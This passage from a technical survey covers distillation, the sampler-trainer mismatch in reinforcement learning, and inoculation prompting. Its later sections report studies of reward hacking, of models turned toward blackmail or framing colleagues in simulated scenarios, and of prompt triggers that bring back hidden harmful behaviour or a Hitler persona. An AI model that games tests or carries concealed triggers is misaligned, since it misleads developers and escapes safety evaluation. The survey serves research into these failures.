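Over 20 updates, training on a fixed set of recent responses worked as well as collecting new ones. The results did depend on which version of the student had written the text. Training on the initial responses reduced disagreement with the teacher most on initial prefixes, and training on fresh text reduced it most on recent prefixes.

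The gains at 16K are within the noise between runs. A second run of the fourth schedule, used as the comparison for the fifth, scored 27.8% at 16K and 30.6% at 32K, differing from the first run by 0.7 and 1.2 points. That variation is too small to explain the gain at 32K.

The final method, R-OPD, trains on fresh text until the average gradient changes no more between rounds than its variation within a round would suggest, then switches permanently to the initial text. Over three runs with each student size, it beat fresh text throughout by 4.4 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter student at 32K, 6.2 points for 1.7 billion and 4.1 points for 8 billion. The automatic trigger contributed little for the smallest student, since R-OPD scored 30.9% and always switching after the fifth round scored 30.8%. Using initial text throughout scored 30.3%, so fresh text adds almost nothing here if long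 responses are acceptable. With a 16K limit, R-OPD's lead over initial text is 3.4 points.

### Against ordinary SFT

Zhang, Yang and colleagues at Optum, who ran the window test, also compared on-policy distillation with SFT on teacher-written responses at similar compute. These are their 8-billion-parameter student's percentage scores. GPQA and MMLU-Pro test subjects outside the training set.

| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
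|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 17.6 | 26.5 |
| SFT on teacher text | 91.3 | 41.7 | 34.6 | 42.2 | 55.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 87.4 | 44.2 | 33.5 | 48.8 | 66.5 |

On competition maths, where responses are longest and exposure bias should do the most harm, SFT and on-policy distillation perform about equally. Outside maths, on-policy distillation does clearly better. But the comparison changes the targets as well as the prefixes, because the SFT text came from a different and slightly stronger teacher, QwQ-32B. The amount of data also differs, with 192,000 examples for SFT and about 31,000 questions for on-policy distillation. Liao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found larger gaps between the two methods, but their comparisons also change both the targets and the prefixes.

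*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of target on teacher-written prefixes, which shows how much the targets matter on their own. The scores are averages over reasoning tests for the first two students and maths tests for the third, each over five runs.

| Target, always on teacher text | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B |
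|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (the teacher's chosen token) | 52.5 | 16.4 | 52.4 |
| Soft, forward divergence | 51.9 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Soft, reversed divergence | 52.9 | 22.8 | 47.7 |
| Hard and soft mixed | 55.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

Changing only the targets moved the score by up to ten points, so a gap of that size between SFT and on-policy distillation may have nothing to do with prefixes.

The mixture's success is surprising because hard and soft targets have the same average gradient, so mixing them would make no difference with unlimited data and a flexible enough student. One proposed explanation is that some tokens, such as the operator in a calculation, must be exactly right, and that hard targets concentrate the student's probability on these tokens while soft targets preserve variety elsewhere. Students trained on the mixture matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's text but more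 closely on their own, even though they never trained on their own text. Prefix mismatch can therefore shrink without on-policy training.

A simple, fixed mixture also beat on-policy distillation by 1.43% on average for the Qwen2.5 3B student, at about a tenth of the training cost. If that difference is on the same scale as the table's scores, on-policy distillation scored 52–53%, within about a point of soft targets on teacher text. These tests mostly need short responses, so errors have little room to build up. Using the mixture on the student's own prefixes also beat ordinary on-policy distillation, so the two methods can be combined.

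To isolate the effect of prefixes, researchers would have to train the same student twice, once on the teacher's text and once on the student's own, with the same teacher, soft targets and divergence, and then test both versions on long responses. Liao and colleagues come close to this comparison, but replay changes only the earlier turns and also gives early turns more weight.

The case for the student's own text looks strongest when the student is a damaged copy of its teacher, as in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*. The student is a model stored with under three bits per parameter, and the teacher is usually the same model at full precision, so the student's text should be familiar to it. After distillation on fixed text, a 0.6-billion-parameter model ended 70% of its MATH-500 responses in repetition, compared with 12% for the full-precision original. Training on its own text cut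 this to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. In matched comparisons across the study, continuing with fixed text for the same number of updates recovered much less. But the training on the student's own text also rewarded correct answers, and this smallest model had a larger teacher, with 1.7 billion parameters, so the gains can't all be attributed to the change of text.

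## When the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities for the same text

Training a model on its own text should make its contexts in training match its contexts in use. In reinforcement learning, a smaller mismatch remains because two different programs run the model. The sampler, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates responses as fast as possible, and the trainer, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes gradients from them. Both use the same parameters and the same context for every token, but they compute slightly different probabilities.

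Developers accept this mismatch for speed. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that generating responses took about 70% of the total time in a training run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Where the differences come from

Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. In a simplified example, adding 0.003 to 1 in BF16 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.001 near 1 and gives 1.0059 in either order. However, FP16 has a smaller range and can't store numbers above about 66,000.

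The sampler and the trainer split up the same sums differently, so they round differently. The sampler's own results can also vary between runs, because it processes requests in batches and the batch size affects the order of additions. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* identifies another source of variation, the number of GPUs that share the model.

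Some developers knowingly widen the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities by running the sampler with 8-bit numbers to save time. Liu and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy significantly unless they corrected for the gap.

Mixture-of-experts models have another source of mismatch. In each layer, a router picks a few of many small networks, called experts, to process each token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can decide which one runs and so change the layer's output a lot. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in the sampler, then ran the same text through the trainer. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one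 layer. The KL divergence between the sampler's and trainer's predictions averaged 0.00154 per token, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model.

These averages are small, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found individual tokens to which the sampler gave a probability of 1 and the trainer a probability of 0.

### From different probabilities to a biased gradient

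Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of a response $y$ in the trainer, $\mu(y)$ its probability in the sampler, and $R(y)$ its reward. Training tries to raise the average reward $\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

This is an average over responses drawn from $\pi$, but the trainer's samples come from $\mu$, so it estimates $\sum_y \mu(y)R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$ instead. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each sample's term by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, which cancels the $\mu$ and restores the right average.

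The bias is easiest to see when every response earns a reward of 1. No update can improve on that, so the correct gradient is zero. Without importance weights, the average gradient for the score of token $a$ is $\mu(a)-\pi(a)$, where $\mu$ is the sampler's probability and $\pi$ is the trainer's. If the sampler gives "12" a probability of 0.91 and the trainer gives it 0.90, training raises the score of "12". The sampler uses the same parameters, so its probability rises too, and the score keeps rising as long as the sampler's probability is higher than the trainer's. Many methods, including GRPO, subtract the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. This removes the bias when all the rewards are equal, but some remains when they differ.

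The problem is worse for tokens to which the sampler gives a high probability and the trainer gives almost none. The gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to the sampled token's score is $1-\pi$, which is almost 1 for these tokens. Each one therefore gets about the largest update that its reward allows, although its correct weight, $\pi/\mu$, is almost zero.

The sampler and the trainer use the same contexts here, so methods that reproduce the decoder's contexts, such as trajectory-aligned training for diffusion models, can't help. Ordinary SFT doesn't have the problem, because its targets come from the reference text and the trainer computes everything else. The bias also differs from the one that Sun and colleagues described for random masking, which averages to zero once the model predicts correctly in every context. In the example here, the gradient still moves the model even though it already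 earns the highest possible reward.

### Small differences over long responses

The weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every ratio is 0.999, a 5,000-token response has a weight of $0.999^{5000}=0.0067$. If every ratio is 1.001, the weight is 148.

Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and only partly cancel. On text from the sampler, the average of $\log(\pi/\mu)$ is minus the KL divergence. Ma and colleagues' measurements give an average log-weight for a 5,000-token response of −3.2 for Qwen3-8B and −7.7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which correspond to weights of 0.04 and 0.0005. Because the weights must average exactly 1, a few responses have very large ones. Exact weights remove the bias, but if the log-weights are normally distributed, 1,000 weighted responses from Qwen3-8B contain only about as much information as two unweighted ones.

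A common compromise weights each token by its own ratio instead of weighting the whole response. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justify this as an approximation. Writing each ratio as $1+\delta_t$, they use

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t .$$

This approximation requires the sum of the $\delta_t$ to be small, which is much stricter than requiring each one to be small. With 5,000 ratios of 0.999, the approximation gives −4, while their actual product is 0.0067.

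Token weights correct the choice of each token after a given prefix, but the prefixes still come from the sampler. This is the prefix problem of exposure bias on a smaller scale, and it leads to a similar quadratic bound. Suppose that the total variation distance between the two programs' next-token predictions is never more than $\Delta$, that the gradient of each token's log-probability has length at most $B$, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over $T$ tokens, the distributions of whole responses differ by at most $T\Delta$, and the gradient of a response's log-probability has length at most $BT$. The bias without any weights is then at most

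$$2\,T\Delta\cdot BT=2B\Delta T^2 .$$

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer proof of the same bound. As in imitation learning, the bound is a worst case, and a real run may be far from it.

### Does the mismatch cause training to collapse?

Reinforcement learning runs often improve for hundreds of updates and then suddenly get much worse. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, saw four runs collapse this way while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve maths problems with tools, and the usual fixes didn't help. The mismatch typically grows before a collapse, but that alone doesn't show that it is the cause, because a model that is already getting worse might also write text on which the sampler and the trainer disagree more.

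The best way to test the mismatch's effect is to remove it and change nothing else. Thinking Machines rewrote the sampler's and trainer's calculations to give identical results, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. The reward collapsed partway through the ordinary run but not when the mismatch was removed. A run that kept the usual sampler but added importance weights was also stable.

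*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) repeats the test with a sampler called VeXact that matches the trainer exactly. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and the ordinary sampler, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model, which has no experts to route between, was also much more stable with VeXact. The mismatch can therefore cause a collapse by itself.

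The same study shows that GRPO can fail even when it uses the right probabilities. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, and this old probability can come from either program. When the trainer recomputed it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered and eventually fell to nearly zero. When the sampler supplied it, the reward still fell to about 0.4. The study's explanation is that training improves the model as the trainer computes it, and some of the improvement is lost when the sampler runs the same parameters. In the first ten updates on GSM8K, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction from what their reward should have produced, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because updates for different tokens share parameters and should sometimes conflict, so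 the measure may capture more than numerical mismatch.

### Better precision, better weights or smaller steps?

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that the number format is the root cause of the mismatch. They chose 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve in 20–80% of attempts, so a sound method should eventually reach nearly 100%. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight on each token, peaked at 82% and 88% and also collapsed. Weighting whole responses and discarding those with large weights was stable and reached 95%, but it was slow. Switching both the sampler and the trainer to FP16 gave 99%, and 39% on AIME 2024 against 34% for the best BF16 method. It also made the mismatch over whole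 responses about 24 times smaller.

Zhang and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on about 13,000 maths problems, collapsed in FP16 much as it did in BF16. Capping the token weights prevented the collapse, as did a learning rate ten times lower, but the other weighting schemes they tried only delayed it. They conclude that the mismatch depends on the parameter values that training reaches, and they propose halving the learning rate at regular intervals. Early in training, the average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more, and they set the interval to 1.8 times the number of steps before that jump. This schedule kept training stable in both formats. But the factor of 1.8 comes from trying a few intervals on two models, so it may not carry over to others.

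The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If a mismatch biases each update and grows as the parameters move, it forms a loop, which developers can break by shrinking either the mismatch or the updates. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) also traces the growth of the mismatch in mixture-of-experts models to the training objective. Zhang and colleagues have no run at the original learning rate in which the sampler and trainer do identical calculations, so we can't tell whether the FP16 run collapsed because of the remaining mismatch or because the learning rate was too high.

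Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with every method and three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests, in percent.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
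| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token weights capped at a fixed value | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens with unusual weights dropped (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that depends on confidence (CIS) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The last row is their own method. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $q$ the sampler's, the token's weight is

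$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)},$$

where the fraction on the right compares the odds in the two programs. If the trainer's odds are twice the sampler's, the weight is 1.5 at $p=0.5$ but only 1.01 at $p=0.99$. Yu and colleagues found that the gap in odds is about equally large at every level of confidence, so they cap the ratio of the odds at 3.3. This limits the weight to 3.07 at $p=0.1$ and 1.23 at $p=0.9$.

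The evidence for their cap is modest. On the last two models, most differences between methods are no larger than the variation between seeds. On the first model, a cap of 3.3 scored best of those they tried, and the other caps above 1 scored between 32.5 and 34.1, slightly below IcePop. FP16 hardly helped, although Qi and colleagues found clear gains from it with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Yu and colleagues' tests of what to avoid are more decisive. Weights above 1 account for 99.96% of the variance, so only the large weights need a cap. When the researchers also raised the small weights to at least one half, the first model's average fell to 6.0%, far below its score before training. Small weights fall on tokens to which the trainer assigns low probability, and an unweighted update on those tokens is both large and wrong.

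Each remedy has its own cost:

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | Narrower range of numbers, so the trainer must scale the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero |
| 32-bit numbers in the sampler only | Nearly three times slower sampling |
| Identical calculations | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short responses in Thinking Machines' test |
| Replaying the sampler's choice of experts in the trainer | 3.45% slower, and a slightly different model to train |
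| Importance weights | Usually an extra forward pass, plus either bias or noise |
| Lower learning rate | Slower learning if the reduction comes too early |

Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra forward pass takes 25% of the training compute. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, as they assume, the extra forward pass adds a third to the original compute, which is 25% of the new total.

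Replaying the choice of experts cut the KL divergence in Ma and colleagues' test from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the level of the ordinary model. But Zheng and colleagues point out that replay trains a model with experts the model would not have picked itself. In their own experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, importance weights alone gave the most stable training when they used each batch of responses for one update. When they made several updates per batch, they needed both replay and limits on the size of each change. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) addresses the mismatch from 8-bit sampling by training in 8 bits as well.

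Even perfect importance weights correct the gradient only for the model as the trainer computes it, while users get the model as the sampler computes it. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap between 95% and 99% in their experiment to this difference, but slow learning from noisy weights could explain it equally well. Running the final parameters through both programs and comparing the scores would settle the question.

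## When a prompt is present in fine-tuning and absent in use

Developers sometimes create a mismatch on purpose by adding an instruction to the training prompts and leaving it out in use. They do this to control which parts of the training data carry over to ordinary use. Unlike a mask, the instruction hides nothing, and the reference response remains a suitable target, which it does not after a wrong token. Training on corrupted contexts prepares a model for mistakes it will encounter, but the model should never see this instruction again after training.

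Suppose a set of programming solutions teaches useful skills, but many of them pass the test in the prompt by just returning the expected output. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developer didn't intend. Rewriting the data may cost too much. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead adds a request for the bad behaviour to every training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and drops it after training. Two groups published the idea in October 2025, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. One paper is by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), and the other is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025).

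### Why a request for a behaviour teaches less of it

Suppose a behaviour depends on one token, and the model gives that token a probability $p$ of 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the token's score is $p-1$, so training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.9. If an instruction in the prompt has already raised the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so the model learns much less about producing the behaviour without the instruction.

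A toy model shows a second effect. Let the log-odds of the behaviour be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,s,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 if it isn't. The number $a$ is the model's general tendency, and $b$ is what the instruction adds. When the instruction is present, $a$ and $b$ receive the same gradient, so they change by the same amount. Suppose training stops when the behaviour has a probability of 0.99 in the training context.

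| Instruction in training | Probability in training context, before | Probability without the instruction, after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated to the behaviour | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Requests the behaviour | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The unrelated instruction doesn't shrink the initial push, but it weakens what the model learns for ordinary use, because half of the change goes into $b$. The request weakens this learning too, and it also shrinks the initial push. In both cases, the model still shows the behaviour with probability 0.99 when the instruction is present. Real networks are far more complicated, but most disputes about inoculation prompting concern the relative size of these two effects.

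A smaller training update is not always desirable. Safety training only on responses that open correctly can change later tokens very little, because once a refusal has begun well, the rest of it is already likely.

### The gap between the request and the data

If an instruction elicits more of a behaviour than the training data contain, training reduces the behaviour instead. Suppose only half of the training responses in the toy model show the behaviour. With the instruction present, the average gradient is $p-0.5=0.45$, so gradient descent lowers the score. By the time the probability with the instruction has fallen to 0.5, the probability without it has dropped from 0.10 to 0.025.

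Researchers found this effect, known as window shifting, in real models by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts with responses of a chosen length. They added instructions to the prompts that ranged from "Respond briefly" to requests for the most detailed answer possible. The change in the model's response length depended on the gap between the length of the training responses and the length the instruction had elicited before training. When the training responses were a quarter as long as those the instruction had originally elicited, the fine-tuned model's responses became about half as long, averaged over the test instructions. The effect was slightly weaker in four other models.

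This suggests a way to strengthen good behaviour, by training on it while requesting the opposite. In tests on response length, this method shifted the average but had no advantage over training with no added instruction when the model was asked for a short answer. The best model trained this way then wrote 19.0% less than the original, compared with 20.1% less for a model trained with no added instruction. Training against the instruction had made the model less responsive to instructions about length. The spread of its average lengths across instructions, relative to their mean, fell from 0.81 to 0.29 when short responses followed requests for very long ones, but was 0.89 after training without any instruction. In a small test on reward hacking, with 100 honest solutions as training data, the choice of instruction made little difference.

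Wichers and colleagues express the same idea as a formula for any trait:

$$\text{change without the instruction}=k\,\big(T_{\text{data}}-T_{\text{instruction}}\big).$$

$T_{\text{data}}$ is the level of the trait in the training responses, $T_{\text{instruction}}$ is the level that the instruction elicits from the untrained model, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits, $k$ was close to 1, but somewhat lower for large changes. The length experiments correspond to a $k$ of about one half on a logarithmic scale.

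The formula also explains some failures, because it applies to traits the developer wants to keep. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, brief responses with a prompt that requested brevity. The model became playful but not brief. When the responses were empathetic and playful and the prompt requested playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so requesting playfulness removed the pressure to learn either trait.

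### What inoculation prevents

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, often in capitals, once the prompt was removed. When they included an instruction to capitalise instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The Spanish instruction also made the model learn to capitalise less than it would have without it.

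The more important experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this broader harm for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow task. The result depended on what the instruction described, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked but a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code did not.

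Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of data, including the programming solutions, and found that instructions which elicited more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Developers can therefore choose an instruction without fine-tuning a model for each candidate, but this method isn't reliable. Instructions that elicited similar amounts of sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) sometimes gave very different results. One result also doesn't fit the smaller-push explanation. For a base model that doesn't follow instructions well, some requests for reward hacking protected against it even though they had elicited none before training.

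The results above come from SFT on fixed responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the training text itself with the instruction present, so the instruction also affects which behaviours it tries. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model had to cheat to earn a reward. It learned to cheat nearly 100% of the time. Without inoculation, it also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. With an inoculation prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but it scored about the same in those scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat.

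The context seems to matter more than the model's stated beliefs. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged, but it ended up more misaligned after reinforcement learning than the model trained without the documents (0.37–0.55 per run against 0.25–0.36). They suggest that the documents were too few to undo an association formed in pretraining.

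Evidence from larger systems is favourable but mixed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. Jose and Stastny mention a replication in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

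### Is the smaller push the whole explanation?

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on "evil" answers, such as advice on manipulating someone to break down their resistance, then scored its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The model scored about 92 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 32 after inoculation with three alternating requests.

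As the explanation predicts, the requests lowered the model's loss on the evil answers before training, from 3.703 to 3.358 per token, while neutral prompts raised it slightly. But this drop only corresponds to raising a typical token's probability from 2.5% to 3.5%, so training pushes on that token almost as hard as it would without the request. If a smaller push protects the model, the reduction must be concentrated on the few tokens that carry the trait, which Grant and colleagues didn't measure separately.

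They also found the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to evil. Inoculation brought the training signal along this direction close to zero. This can't be the main reason inoculation works, because removing that part of the signal in ordinary fine-tuning only lowered the score from 90.0 to 89.6, and removing it during inoculation didn't weaken the protection.

Inoculation had almost no effect on a model that was already very evil, lowering its evil score by only 0.7 points more than ordinary training on the same data did. A likely reason is that training puts little pressure on a model to learn behaviour it already shows, so the instruction has little pressure to remove.

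The rival explanation is the second effect in the toy model, where a model learns to show a trait only when certain features of the training context are present. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that fixed, arbitrary prompts can prevent traits from generalising, and that inoculation weakens the desired traits in the same way. Some of the reported benefit of inoculation could therefore come from having any fixed prompt, regardless of its content.

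Grant and colleagues' neutral and random prompts barely protected their model, which kept 95–97% of the trait, so the content of the instruction matters. But they also saw signs of conditionalization. Much of the evil that remained after inoculation disappeared when they changed the system prompt (the general instructions placed before a conversation) for testing. A single fixed request also protected far better than three alternating ones. The sycophancy score was 5.6 with the fixed request, 41.1 with the alternating ones and 94.1 without inoculation. A fixed prompt gives the model one constant feature to attach the trait to, and Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the instruction from example to example reduces conditionalization. However, the fixed request also blocks good traits. When the evil answers were in capital letters, even the three alternating requests cut the model's use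 of capitals from 99% to 55%.

### Behaviour that stays tied to the prompt

A model that has learned to show a behaviour only under certain prompts should show it again when a similar prompt appears in use, and Dubiński and colleagues found that this happens. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model seemed well behaved without a system prompt but gave harmful answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

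In another experiment, the training data led the model to take on the persona of Hitler when a question used a special format, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. With no system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers, but with the inoculation prompt present, the inoculated models did so in nearly all answers. The behaviour also returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% under the "be funny" prompt. With a second inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that one.

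Other work supports the general finding. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented token in its inoculation prompts, reports that a prompt containing the token raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. Negating the prompt often failed to prevent this, and ordinary words such as "simulation" gave smaller increases. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought a behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state in training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording, which may be why the triggers are hard to guess from the text alone.

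Wichers and colleagues looked at a less surprising trigger, a direct request for the bad behaviour. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply, and one of the two also became more willing to follow harmful requests in general.

Despite these results, inoculation can still be better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which would usually leave the behaviour present under all prompts. Dubiński and colleagues agree that it can be beneficial. The greater danger is false confidence, because a standard safety test is unlikely to contain the trigger, and a developer who doesn't know about the bad data can't easily guess what to test for.

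Their experiments also suggest why results from production look better. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, that prompt later elicited harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 gave no harmful answers under benign or opposite prompts. The advantage of self-written answers didn't hold for every model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. In reinforcement learning, the model usually trains on both its own text and its own reasoning. Cheating on a test may also be easier to present as harmless than a Nazi persona.

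### Repairs

The most direct fix is to show the model what to do when the instruction is absent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called stratified inoculation prompting. Developers find a small set of clean examples, which show the desired behaviour without the bad one, and pair them with varied, neutral prompts. They repeat the clean examples until these make up a quarter of the training data. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the toy model, the clean examples correspond to training on $a$ alone, with the correct target.

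With only 5% clean examples, the method reduced the bad behaviour under other prompts in all six setups, and on average kept more of the desired behaviour than ordinary inoculation did. Part of the gain comes from repeating the clean examples, but the method also beat ordinary inoculation with the same repetition, so the choice of prompts matters too. The method requires care in choosing clean examples, because mistaking a bad example for a clean one did much more damage than the reverse.

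The behaviour can still return if someone types the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore replaced up to half of the bad responses under that prompt with clean ones. The behaviour under the prompt fell roughly in proportion, as expected of a model that learns to match its data. They also tried tying the behaviour to a password as well as the prompt, so that a service could delete the password from users' messages.

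A second repair replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train these weights on the bad behaviour alone, attach them, frozen, while the model trains on the mixed data, and then discard them. Like an instruction, the weights reduce the training pressure towards the bad behaviour, but they don't depend on the model's willingness or ability to follow instructions. The method worked in three cases where instructions did badly: writing in a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech that the model refused to write, and a base model. It also left fewer unexpected triggers. Its average results over nine setups were better than those of ordinary inoculation, but the confidence intervals were wide, and the versions that preserved more of the desired behaviour suppressed less of the bad.

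Neither inoculation prompts nor adapters reliably remove the behaviour that the model was trained on. Kohonen, a co-author of the adapter study, points out in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* that on prompts like those in training, inoculation prompts suppressed the narrow bad behaviour in only two of six setups, and adapters did so in four. Programming tasks are a hard case because they contain many cues that resemble the training data.

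Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with a new token that they train to elicit the behaviour and then remove from the deployed model, so that users can't type it. The method outperformed other forms of inoculation and also worked on reward hacking, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis of the model's activations suggests that the behaviour remains in the model, in a part of the input space that users can't reach. That may be enough for a company that controls every input to its model, but it offers less assurance once other people have the weights.
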